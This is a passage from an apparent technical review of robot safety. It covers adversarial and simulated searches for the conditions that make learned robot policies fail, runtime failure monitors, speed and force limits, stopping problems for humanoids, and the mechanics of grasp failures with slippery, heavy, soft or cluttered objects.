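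Sagar and colleagues compared search methods on 500 pairs of runs, each with one success and one failure, by checking whether each method ranked the failure as riskier. The PPO agent did so in 80.7 percent of cases, averaged over three tasks. Two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and SAC, scored 75.0 and 52.2 percent, where chance is 50 percent. GPT-4o, given five worked examples, scored 54.3 percent, but it is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

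In four simulated tasks, the agent was 61 to 80 percent accurate on changes it had never encountered. On a real arm, it correctly ranked four objects by difficulty, including one that was new to it. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a random order would be right one time in 24. The ranking was more clearly useful for retraining. Fine-tuning a lifting policy on the failures the agent ranked first raised the policy's accuracy from 67.9 to 92.8 percent with 1.3 gigabytes of data. Fine-tuning on all the known failures took 9 gigabytes and reached only 85.5 percent.

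The method extrapolates from existing runs, and Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that some points in the space do not correspond to any physically possible scene. Its output is therefore a ranked list of suspected triggering conditions.

A language model can also direct the search. In the navigation study by Hodge and colleagues, one model writes an obstacle layout, another criticises it, and a simulator runs the result 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or reaches too few of its targets, the first model writes a similar layout. Otherwise it must write a different one. Over 512 layouts, this method produced more collisions and fewer successful runs than random placement, but it covered less of the range of possible layouts. The model usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and sometimes exceeded it. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the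 method alongside random tests.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* found much the same trade-off in its review of 159 articles on driving. Methods that optimise for danger mostly produced hazardous scenarios, but these were artificial, and the search could get stuck around one bad case. The review recommends combining these methods with recorded traffic and with methods that cover the ODD more evenly.

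### Making a walking robot fall on flat ground

Triggering conditions are harder to find for walking robots because a fall often depends on a sequence of events. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find such sequences. It mainly tests a learned controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller had performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American contest for robots in caves and tunnels, and it rarely failed in the field.

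They trained an adversary, a second network that receives the same observations as the controller. Every 0.02 seconds it could alter three things within set limits:

- the commanded speed, by up to 0.5 metres per second, and the turning rate, by up to 0.5 radians per second
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees
- the forces on its feet, by up to 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag

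The adversary lost reward for every step on which the robot stayed up, and gained reward when the body tilted or shook, or when the motors exceeded their torque limits. Shi and colleagues also tried reversing the controller's own reward. The adversary trained this way made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall.

An unrestricted adversary tends to flip between extreme values, which real sensors seldom do. Shi and colleagues therefore let each value change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, and added a penalty in training that kept the network's outputs smooth. They based the 3-degree limit on measurements of the real robot. When it walked on a flat indoor floor, motion capture showed that its orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3 degrees.

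Speed commands and orientation errors together toppled the robot on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality, though the real test stopped just before the robot hit the floor. When the testers reduced the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both. In simulation, no single kind of disturbance could topple it within the limits, but any two kinds together could.

Shi and colleagues also compared the adversary with ordinary tests on a simpler controller without vision. Four standard push tests, with forces of up to 100 newtons, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary succeeded every time. They then gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the simulated robot fall using joysticks, and three succeeded. These results are good evidence that neither random pushes nor human intuition can replace search.

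The search may find implausible cases. The orientation errors are realistic in size, but their timing may not be, because the adversary observes the robot and chooses each error to make it fail. Real sensor errors are not chosen this way. Shi and colleagues argue that estimation errors grow on slippery or uneven ground and that the risk in operation is not negligible, but they do not estimate how often a harmful sequence would occur. In the risk formula given earlier, their experiment shows that P(B | T) can be high but leaves P(T) unknown.

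In SOTIF terms, a wrong orientation estimate is an output insufficiency of one element, and the triggering condition would be whatever in the surroundings produced it, perhaps a slippery slope. A developer who finds such a failure still has to look for that condition.

To keep its test conditions plausible, *SafeFall* (2025) instead started from real falls. It identified six causes of humanoid falls in hardware experiments and reproduced them in simulation, one to three at a time, according to how often they had occurred together. For example, it combined sensor drift with a push, and a slipping foot with a control delay. The resulting 81,920 simulated runs had realistic causes, but this method cannot reveal a kind of cause that nobody has yet seen on a real robot.

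Search also helps repair the policy. Shi and colleagues retrained the ANYmal controller with the adversary active in 5 percent of simulated runs. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the robot even with orientation errors of 5 degrees, and the real robot withstood the attack while an operator also pushed it. The retrained controller followed speed commands about as accurately as before. *Keep on Going* (2025) has since applied adversarial training to humanoids.

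One round of adversarial search and retraining may not be enough. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a controller without sideways pushes. The first adversary exploited pushes to the left. After they retrained the controller against those pushes, a second adversary could still make the robot fall to the right. Each search tends to settle on one kind of attack, so failing to find a triggering condition is weak evidence that none exists.

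### From a failure to a triggering condition

A failed run alone is not enough to identify the triggering condition. Suppose a search in simulation finds a run in which the kitchen robot falls while the bottle is full, the floor is wet, the light is dim, a chair has moved and the user has phrased the request unusually. Any of these conditions could be irrelevant to the fall.

When a search finds a failure, the first step is to repeat the run, because many policies have a random element and fail occasionally under any conditions. If the robot falls in one ordinary run out of 100, a search through 5,000 scenarios will produce about 50 falls that the scenarios did not cause. The original run can't be counted among the repeats, because the search picked the scenario for that run's bad result.

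Next, the tester finds the fewest changes that still produce the failure. A quick way is to undo half of the changes. If the robot still falls as often, the tester leaves them out, and otherwise tries undoing smaller groups. The tester can also make each change smaller. When Shi and colleagues reduced the orientation error from 3 degrees to 2, the falls stopped. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes this part of the search by looking for the smallest changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail.

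Then the tester removes each remaining change in turn and leaves the others in place. Here are some invented results for the kitchen robot.

| Bottle | Floor | Light | Falls in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Wet | Dim | 20 |
| Empty | Wet | Dim | 2 |
| Full | Dry | Dim | 1 |
| Full | Wet | Bright | 19 |
| Empty | Dry | Bright | 1 |

The triggering condition is a full bottle on a wet floor, regardless of the light. A tester who changed only one thing at a time from the normal case would probably have missed it.

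Skipping this step can produce a false label. Hodge and colleagues name dense clusters of obstacles near the start as a triggering condition, based on the descriptions of two bad layouts. One layout was a revision of the other that thinned out the obstacles near the start. Collisions fell from 144 to the 89 mentioned earlier, but the number of runs in which the robot ran out of time rose from 2 to 15, and its average reward got much worse. The cluster may explain some of the collisions, but it does not explain why the robot ran out of time more often after the obstacles were thinned out.

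Finally, the tester confirms the condition by running the hardware with and without the suspected trigger. This moves the scenario from ISO 21448's area 3 (unknown hazardous) to area 2 (known hazardous).

### Do simulated failures happen on real robots?

Testing on hardware matters because simulators use simplified models of contact. A simulated foot may slip on a surface where a real one would hold, or the reverse. The experiment on the real ANYmal does not rule out such errors, because Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the foot forces accurately on hardware and left them out. The agreement they found between simulation and hardware covers only commands and orientation errors.

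Majumdar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of predicted and real failures, though without simulating any physics. They took camera images from the start of normal runs and had an image generator change one factor in each, for example by adding a person near the table. A second model threw out bad edits. The policy's own encoder then turned each edited image into a vector, and the software measured how far it lay from the vectors of normal images. An image counted as anomalous if this distance exceeded a threshold, which they set so that the share of normal images flagged matched the policy's normal failure rate. The predicted success rate under factor f is

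R_f ≈ 1 − α_f,

where α_f is the share of edited images that count as anomalous.

They checked the predictions for two policies and 12 factors, with at least 20 real trials for each combination. The rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. The predicted rates were off by 10 and 19 percentage points on average, about the uncertainty expected from 20 trials. The method also correctly predicted that table height would matter much more than a person nearby.

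The predictions were good enough to guide retraining. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three conditions that looked worst: blue light, a blue background and a changed table height. Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

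*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to predict how robot policies would perform. The predictions correlated strongly with real success rates for new backgrounds and distracting objects. All the policies handled unfamiliar objects so badly that their results were hard to tell apart. Testers also searched for unsafe behaviour in the generated videos and reproduced some of it on real robots.

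All of these changes are visible to a camera. Majumdar and colleagues note that their method cannot detect changes a camera can't see, such as a heavier object that looks the same, and neither study varied friction. The evidence that simulated failures also happen on real robots is therefore weakest for the conditions that most distinguish robots from cars. If a robot falls in simulation with a full bottle on a wet floor, that is a good reason to repeat the test on real wet tiles, with the robot on a tether.

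## The case for limiting harm without knowing the trigger

A robot arm that moves slowly and pushes gently will rarely injure someone it bumps into, whether the cause was glare, an odd instruction or an unfamiliar cup. If a trustworthy layer outside the policy enforces limits on speed, force and distance, developers can reduce the harm even from triggers they never found. A monitor that detects a failing run early enough to stop it can also do this.

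The risk formula for listed triggers leaves out any trigger that nobody thought of, and this approach avoids that problem. Suppose that hazardous behaviour leads to harm with probability at most h, whatever its cause, as long as the layer's assumptions hold. With B for hazardous behaviour and A for the assumptions holding,

P(harm) ≤ h · P(B) + P(B and not A).

Developers can estimate P(B) by counting failures in ordinary use, without knowing what caused them. If the robot misbehaves on one trip in 100 and h is 1 in 10,000, the first term comes to one injury in a million trips. The second term covers trips on which the robot misbehaves and the layer's assumptions also fail, and the approach works only if that term is small.

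In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues that a robot needs a safety layer that behaves predictably even when its AI misperceives the scene. Sharif wants to replace the fence around an industrial robot with software boundaries that widen and narrow as the robot and nearby people move. Sharif co-runs a robot-safety company, 3Laws, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), likewise recommends hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands.

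Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that deployed robots will eventually meet situations they handle badly, however much training data they have, and that some of their failures may be "difficult or impossible for system designers to anticipate beforehand". Agia therefore wants monitors around the policy as well as better training. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, give a similar reason for building a monitor that needs no examples of failure. One of their policies only had to put a square on a peg, but it sometimes failed to pick the square up, dropped it or left it tilted.

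### Limits on speed, force and distance

Limits of this kind come from machinery safety, a separate tradition from SOTIF. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2025 edition adds continuous monitoring of the speed of the robot's parts and software limits on where the robot may move. These limits can change with the operating conditions. The edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, earlier guidance on robots that work beside people. Engineers call a monitoring or limiting function safety-rated if they have shown that its equipment and software fail rarely enough.

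With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

d = v_p (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s,

where v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the time the system takes to react, and t_s and d_s are the time and distance the robot takes to stop. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s and an arm moving at 1 m/s that reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.4, over 20 centimetres. The distance is about 1.4 metres, plus a margin for sensor errors. If a heavy load doubles the stopping time and distance, it rises to 2.2 metres. The calculation doesn't include the reason for the arm's movement, but it does depend on the load.

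Power and force limiting allows contact but limits its severity. According to Feng and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 lists the force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. The third protection is the protective stop, which halts the robot when it exceeds a limit or someone comes too close.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

An arm bolted to the floor is normally safe once it has stopped and lost power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this a fail-passive safe state and finds that ISO 10218:2025 and ISO/TS 15066 both take it for granted. A walking humanoid has no such state. As a rough model, treat it as a rigid rod standing on its feet, with its mass at a height l of 0.9 metres. Without control, a small lean θ₀ grows as

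θ(t) ≈ θ₀ · cosh(t / √(l/g)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A lean of 2 degrees becomes about 5 degrees after half a second and 27 degrees after a second.

A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has halted and then cuts power. The humanoid workcell in the feasibility study avoids a category 0 stop because the robot would fall. Its stop looks more like category 1, but the study leaves the classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops internally and whether it ever cuts power. Existing standards cover the sensors and logic that command the stop, but no machinery standard yet covers how a legged robot should carry it out.

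Humanoids pose a problem for the third view. The layer is supposed to limit harm whatever the policy does, but to stop a humanoid it needs a balance controller, which is often a learned policy too.

ISO is drafting a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. The British trade association MTA published the reasons for the proposal in 2025: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not address industrial workplaces. The Serbian standards institute's entry, *Robotics — Part 1*, dates a working-draft stage to 21 June 2025. ISO's catalogue entry for *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* now lists a committee draft under consultation, stage 30.20. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year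 timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would mean publication in mid-2028.

The draft's scope defines "actively controlled stability" as needing active control to stay balanced, with possible instability when power is lost. This covers the stopping problem, but the scope does not define a safe stop. It includes only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it excludes dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. The kitchen robot from the earlier examples would be outside the standard. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

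### How a monitor notices a failing run

A runtime monitor scores each moment of a run and raises an alarm when the score gets too high. Agia's method, STAC, computes its score by comparing successive action chunks. If a chunk holds 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before predicting again, the last eight actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A policy that is working well should predict roughly the same actions both times, while a failing one may plan to pass an obstacle on the left and then, a moment later, on the right.

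A single pair of chunks is not enough for the comparison, since both routes may be good and the policy picks between them partly at random. STAC therefore samples many chunks each time and measures the statistical distance D between the two sets. The score is the running total,

η_t = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_t,

so it also rises when a robot jitters slightly throughout the run. A policy that calmly does the wrong thing keeps a low score. For such cases Agia adds a vision-language model, which receives the task description and a video of the run so far and judges whether the robot is making progress. The combined system is called Sentinel.

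*SAFE* (2025) predicts failure from the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before they become actions. A small network learns from successful and failed runs which features tend to go with failure. Each run needs only a success or failure label, and the time of failure does not need to be marked. FAIL-Detect, the monitor by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, learns from successful runs alone. Its best-performing score comes from a model that turns familiar observations into ordinary random noise. Unfamiliar observations produce unusually large values, which the monitor treats as a warning.

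All three methods set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses successful runs held back from training. Suppose the developers have 19 such runs and record the highest score in each. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19, so a threshold at the highest of the 19 gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. *SAFE* and FAIL-Detect vary the threshold during the run, because some phases of a task normally score higher than others.

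The guarantee applies only to false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it, so developers have to measure separately how many failures a monitor catches.

### What the monitors caught

Agia tested the monitors on policies that generate motion from random noise. In a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, STAC caught 99 percent of erratic failures and raised false alarms in 6 percent of successful runs. In tests where the robots mostly failed calmly, STAC caught only 44 percent of failures, while Sentinel caught 93 percent. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Agia set the threshold from only ten runs, so the ranking argument cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11. Agia says Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed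 to predict them.

The *SAFE* experiments included 13 tasks on a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs each. The monitor scored a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one about 87 percent of the time on tasks it was trained on, but only 64 percent of the time on new tasks, where guessing would give 50 percent. The false-alarm guarantee also failed on new tasks in three of the five test settings.

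FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. These figures use the best score for each setting, chosen after the fact, so a developer who had to choose one beforehand would probably do worse. On average, the fastest alarms came before a successful run would have finished.

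Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found a more serious problem when they crumpled the towel at the start or swapped in a green one. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most of the scores they tested became less accurate, and a monitor sometimes flagged most runs as failures, including nearly all the successful ones. New thresholds set from successful runs in the changed setting were meant to correct this, but someone first has to notice that the towel matters.

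Several 2026 monitors are designed to warn earlier. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the consistency and size of the action chunks. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) scores each chunk before the robot carries it out. One network rates the current camera images, and another predicts how that rating will change if the robot carries out the chunk. The prediction adds about 14 milliseconds. The paper compares several monitors on the same simulated runs of two VLAs, using a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began.

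| Monitor | OpenVLA: failures caught (of 75) | Average alarm | π0: failures caught (of 60) | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* (simpler network) | 37 | 5.0% of the run late | 51 | 1.9% late |
| FAIL-Detect (best score) | 23 | 7.4% late | 51 | 9.7% late |
| *ReAP* | 61 | 8.1% early | 47 | 4.5% early |

For OpenVLA, *ReAP*'s lead is about 43 control steps in a run of 535. It raises a false alarm in roughly 27 percent of successful OpenVLA runs, a rate implied by its balanced accuracy of 77 percent, compared with about 5 percent for π0. Its balanced accuracy averaged 80 percent on three real tasks but fell to 68 percent on unfamiliar simulated tasks. The real robot kept running after each alarm, so the results don't show how many failures a stop would have prevented.

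In *Progress Probes*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to estimate from a VLA's internal features how much of the task remains. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule, and it needs only successful runs for training. In simulation, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it had caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through a run, 19 percent by halfway and 64 percent by the end. On a real arm, it did worse than chance at recognising spilled coffee beans, which take up little of the image. It did well on that task when they left the task out of training, which suggests that 20 runs per task are too few to trust either result.

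These monitors are useful, but they are far from making triggers irrelevant. In their survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) find little formal support for the safety of long tasks that involve contact, and call interventions triggered by uncertainty immature.

### A heavy box, a staircase and the wrong bottle

If a robot arm drops a 5-kilogram box from 1.5 metres, the box reaches the floor with about 74 joules of kinetic energy. While the arm is carrying the box at 0.25 m/s, with a combined moving mass of 15 kilograms, their kinetic energy is only about half a joule. Limiting the arm's speed therefore barely reduces the harm a dropped box can do. Limits on weight and lifting height are more effective, as is keeping people out from under the load.

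A force limit can even cause the drop. Two fingers that hold a box by friction must each press with at least

F = mg / 2μ,

where m is the mass of the box and μ the friction coefficient. For this box the force is 49 newtons at μ = 0.5 and 123 newtons at μ = 0.2. A gripper limited to 100 newtons would hold the box dry and could drop it wet. A monitor has little time to help, because the fall takes just over half a second. In one of the real failures in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the object had slipped out of the gripper.

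Slowing a 60-kilogram humanoid on a staircase from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s removes about 22 joules of kinetic energy. A fall on level ground that lowers its centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, and tumbling down ten steps of 17 centimetres adds another 1,000. Walking slowly may prevent some falls, but it barely reduces the energy of the rest. A protective stop mid-stride helps only if the next foothold will bear the robot. The most reliable protection is to keep people off the stairs below, which works for any trigger, provided the closed area extends as far as the robot could tumble. None of the monitors above does this, since they were tested only on manipulation tasks.

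In the third case, someone asks for water and the robot hands over a bottle of drain cleaner. The robot has kept to every limit on speed, force and distance, its action chunks may be consistent, and it is on schedule. A vision-language monitor might detect the mistake from the label, if the label faces the camera and the task description makes clear which bottle is wrong. Otherwise, the effective limit is to keep dangerous bottles out of the robot's reach, which requires someone to decide which bottles are dangerous.

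### Confining the analysis to the assumptions

Supporters of the third view can reply that developers still have a much shorter list to compile, because they need to find only the conditions under which a protection stops working, not everything that might confuse the policy.

| Protection | Assumption | Conditions that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot stops within the calculated distance, and its sensors detect people | Heavy load, slippery floor, person hidden by a shelf |
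| Limited grip force | The object is light and dry enough to hold | Full bottle, condensation |
| Controlled stop of a legged robot | The next foothold will bear it | Stairs, wet tiles |
| Runtime monitor | Successful runs resemble those that set the threshold | New task, green towel |
| Restricted reach | Everything within reach is safe to hand over | Drain cleaner on the shelf |

This is a good reply. Developers can examine such a list with the methods of Clause 7, and much of it will still apply after retraining, except the row on monitors. A retrained policy may have quite different weaknesses, but a heavy load will still lengthen the stopping distance.

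Limiting harm does less to reduce the need to find physical triggers than visual ones. Suppose, as before, that the robot misbehaves on one trip in 100, and that the layer's assumptions also fail on one trip in 100. If the two are independent, they coincide on one trip in 10,000, and the second term of the formula is 100 times the first. But they may well not be independent, because a wet floor can make the robot slip and also keep it from stopping as intended. In the worst case they always coincide, and the bound rises to one injury in 100 trips. A developer with good limits can worry less about glare or a strange background, but still has to find out how much weight and how little friction the robot can handle.

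## Do object properties and clutter predict when a grasp fails?

Basic mechanics predicts some dropped objects before anyone runs a test. Two fingers that hold an object by friction must each press with at least

F = γmg / 2μ,

where γ is a safety factor of 1 or more and the rest is the earlier formula for the 5-kilogram box, with mass m and friction coefficient μ. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-REX*, use it to explain why robot hands drop heavy or slippery things.

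A 0.5-kilogram bottle weighs 4.9 newtons. If two fingers each press on it with 10 newtons and the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, the grip can support 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10 newtons, about twice the weight. If the bottle is wet and μ falls to 0.2, the grip can support only 4 newtons, and the bottle slips.

Two changes that are harmless separately can together cause a drop. With the same 10 newtons per finger, the gripper holds a 0.9-kilogram bottle (8.8 newtons) at μ = 0.5 and the 0.5-kilogram bottle at μ = 0.3. It drops the 0.9-kilogram bottle at μ = 0.3 because the grip then supports only 6 newtons.

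An off-centre grip requires much more force. If the bottle is lying on its side and the fingers pick it up 5 centimetres from its centre of mass, its weight produces a torque of about 0.25 newton-metres, which turns the bottle around the line between the fingertips. Two soft pads, each pressing with force F spread evenly over a circle of radius r, can resist a torque of at most (4/3)μFr. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.5 and a radius of 1 centimetre, each finger would have to press with about 37 newtons to stop the bottle turning, compared with 4.9 newtons to support its weight.

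The robot can't always press harder, because too much force damages a fragile object. If the bottle is thin plastic that crumples at 8 newtons per finger, the robot can hold it dry with a force between 4.9 and 8 newtons per finger. At μ = 0.2, it would need more than 12 newtons per finger, which would crumple the bottle.

### Mass and friction

In one hardware test, a policy called CrossDex failed most often with the lightest object, although the formula implies that light objects are easy to grasp. Lou and colleagues made three versions of a Y-shaped object that differed only in mass, and a Franka arm with a robot hand tried to grasp each one ten times per policy. CrossDex had trained in simulation with masses from 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms, so all three versions were lighter than any object in its training. It succeeded nine times with the 324-gram version, seven times with the 206-gram version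 and four times with the 117-gram version. The policy that Lou and colleagues propose, which receives an estimate of the mass, succeeded nine or ten times with each.

Ten trials per version is a small sample, and the two policies differ in more than their knowledge of mass. But another test supports the same conclusion. Lou and colleagues trained separate policies for three 3D-printed copies of one object, which weighed 82, 125 and 218 grams. Each policy succeeded in 75 to 95 percent of attempts at its own mass and in 15 to 40 percent at the other two. The policies for the lightest and heaviest copies each succeeded in only 15 percent of attempts at the other's mass. Too little force let the heavy copy slip, and too much made the light one bounce out of the hand. For these policies, the difference from the training mass predicts failure better than the mass itself.

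The paper's evidence on heavy household objects is weaker. Lou and colleagues say two earlier methods dropped objects because they were trained with masses near 0.1 kilograms, and name Spam, ketchup and Nutella as too heavy for these methods. But elsewhere they write that they limited the comparison with one of the methods to objects of about that mass. They also found that a heavy spray bottle could stay in the hand because its nozzle caught between the fingers, an effect the friction formula does not cover.

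An unusual mass is hard to detect from camera images. A vision-language model estimated the mass of six objects from images, and every estimate was too high, by a factor of 1.4 to 5. Pushing the object and fitting a simulation to its motion reduced the error to 12 percent or less, but this required half an hour to build a 3D model and then, for most objects, up to 20 minutes for the fitting.

The closest controlled comparison for friction is in simulation. In *PiHand*, Berndt, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained policies to move objects along a set path with a pair of simulated hands. They compared their own policy, which builds on recordings of hands and objects moving together, with one that builds on hand motion alone and one that has no such prior knowledge. The table gives success rates in percent on objects that none of the policies had trained with.

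| Policy | Normal | Half the friction | Twice the mass | Four times the mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PiHand* | 72.4 | 68.5 | 71.4 | 64.0 |
| Hand motion only | 62.8 | 58.5 | 40.3 | 20.6 |
| No prior knowledge | 58.5 | 53.8 | 48.2 | 27.6 |

In the formula, halving the friction or doubling the mass doubles the force needed. In the simulation, however, each policy lost 4 or 5 points with half the friction and between 1 and 22 with double the mass. One reason may be that the hands can support an object from below, where friction matters less. Extra weight can also pull the fingers away from the positions the policy commands. Quadrupling the mass barely affects one policy but severely degrades another, so listing "heavy object" as a trigger is of little use until someone has tested the policy in question. Berndt and colleagues trained each policy only once. They also changed one factor at a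 time, so the results don't show what happens when an object is both heavy and slippery.

### Slips, stops and empty hands

*Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of grasping without a camera, gives the most detailed record of how grasps fail. The study used a LEAP Hand, a robot hand with 16 joints, fitted with 44 touch channels and mounted on an xArm6 arm. A policy trained only in simulation tried to lift each of 20 objects, mostly rigid 3D-printed shapes, five times, and succeeded in 27 of the 100 attempts. Of the 73 failures, 35 were slips during lifting, 23 were emergency stops after the robot reached a safety limit, and 15 were empty grasps, in which the hand never got enough contact with the object.

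| Object | Lifted | Slip | Emergency stop | Empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Big egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hourglass | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All 20 objects | 27 | 35 | 23 | 15 |

Five attempts per object are too few to rank most of the objects by success. If every object had the same 27 percent chance of success, about four of the 20 would fail all five times by luck, and three did. The type of failure is much less likely to be luck. Every failure with the ball and the cylinder was a slip, and every failure with the two eggs was an empty grasp, so in this experiment shape predicted the type of failure better than it predicted whether a grasp would fail.

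Luo and colleagues attribute the slips to the small contact area. Round objects touch the fingers only at points or along lines, so a small error in friction or finger position can make them slip. The same sensitivity makes simulation unreliable. The policy lifted the ball in 56 percent of simulated attempts but never in reality. It lifted a combined cube and ball in all 50 simulated attempts but in only one in five attempts on the real robot. The real test required a lift of 3 centimetres instead of 1.5, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

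Losing the object after contact is also the main problem for hands that use cameras. On the *OmniDex* (2026) benchmark, 96 percent of the grasps that failed to hold the object had made enough contact but then lost stability. *T(R,O) Grasp++* (2026) sorted real failures with more than 40 objects and also singles out grip stability as something to improve.

### Long and soft objects

In *TacDexGrasp*, Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether better grip control can compensate for awkward objects. They used a LEAP Hand on a UR5e arm, with a touch sensor on each of its four fingertips, and 12 objects weighing 20 to 200 grams. Their controller measures the sideways and inward forces at each fingertip and presses harder when the ratio of sideways to inward force approaches its running estimate of the friction coefficient. It does not require the object's mass or friction in advance.

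A controller that stops an object from sliding at the fingertips also prevents most turning. When three or more fingertips touch a rigid object at points that are not on one line, the object cannot turn without sliding at one of them. In a two-finger gripper, the object can still turn around the line between the fingers.

Ke and colleagues compared the controller with BODex, which closes the hand to a planned position without touch feedback, and COP, which squeezes after it detects a slip. The table gives success rates in percent on the real robot, from 20 trials per cell.

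| Objects | BODex | COP | *TacDexGrasp* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid (such as an apple or a biscuit box) | 100 | 70 | 95 |
| Soft (such as a bag of crisps or a soft toy) | 70 | 55 | 75 |
| Long (such as a shampoo bottle) | 45 | 25 | 80 |

Length predicted failure strongly for BODex but fairly weakly for *TacDexGrasp*, although the hand and the objects were the same. Results also varied between objects in the same category. *TacDexGrasp* held the soft toy in all five trials but held half-empty tissue packs and bags of sweets in only three each, because they changed shape and the contact moved off the sensors.

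*The Language of Deformation* (Cuiral-Zueco, Hardman and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why "soft" is too broad a category. When clay deforms permanently, the fingers have to keep squeezing or the clay slips out. When a thin filament is about to buckle, they have to loosen their grip before it snaps. A robot that responds to both in the same way will make one of them worse. In trials with a balloon, clay, paper and a filament, a magnetic sensor in the fingertip produced a recognisably different signal for each event. The filament's snap changed the force by only about 0.2 newtons, which is close to the noise of a typical wrist sensor. The trials demonstrated only sensing, so they give no success rates for a robot that acts on the signals.

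The current shape of a rope or cloth can matter as much as its material. In *DeformGen*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to thread a rope through a clip, pack a soft toy and fold a cloth. Policies trained on one demonstration succeeded in 0 to 7.5 percent of runs when the object started in a new shape. Lin and colleagues then trained the VLA π0 on 1,000 generated demonstrations of the rope task. It succeeded in 56 percent of runs when the demonstrations varied only the rope's position and rotation, and in 99 percent when they also varied its shape. Cloth remained difficult, and the best policy in the main comparison folded it in 27.5 percent of runs. Policies typically failed by misplacing the grasp on a badly crumpled object or by letting go too early.

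Transparent and shiny objects cause problems earlier, when the robot locates them. Many depth cameras project infrared light and measure what comes back. Glass lets much of that light through and polished metal reflects it elsewhere, so a bottle may appear as a hole or as part of the table behind it. None of the experiments above compared a clear or shiny object with an opaque copy, so they don't show how often this makes a grasp fail. The blind hand doesn't have this problem, but its 27 percent success rate is too low to make it an alternative yet.

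### Four ways clutter causes failure

As a trigger, "clutter" is even less specific than "soft". Neighbouring objects can hide the target, block the arm's path, get knocked over or be mistaken for the target, and each problem needs a different test.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested a VLA with an added module that picks out the target in the camera image. On the real robot, the module greatly reduced how often the VLA went for the wrong object, but the module still failed when one object covered much of another. In one run it merged a mustard bottle with the mayonnaise bottle in front of it, and such errors can send the gripper into the target. These failures were less common than poor grasps of correctly identified targets.

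A blocked path was the most frequent cause of failure in *ProgVLA* (2026), accounting for ten of 32 failed trials on a real robot. For example, a pot stood between the arm and the red cup it was meant to fetch. Hidden surfaces can make this problem worse. In *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection* (2026), a baseline that planned from a single partial view chose grasps that looked sound but left no room for the approach, so the real robot hit the target or nearby objects.

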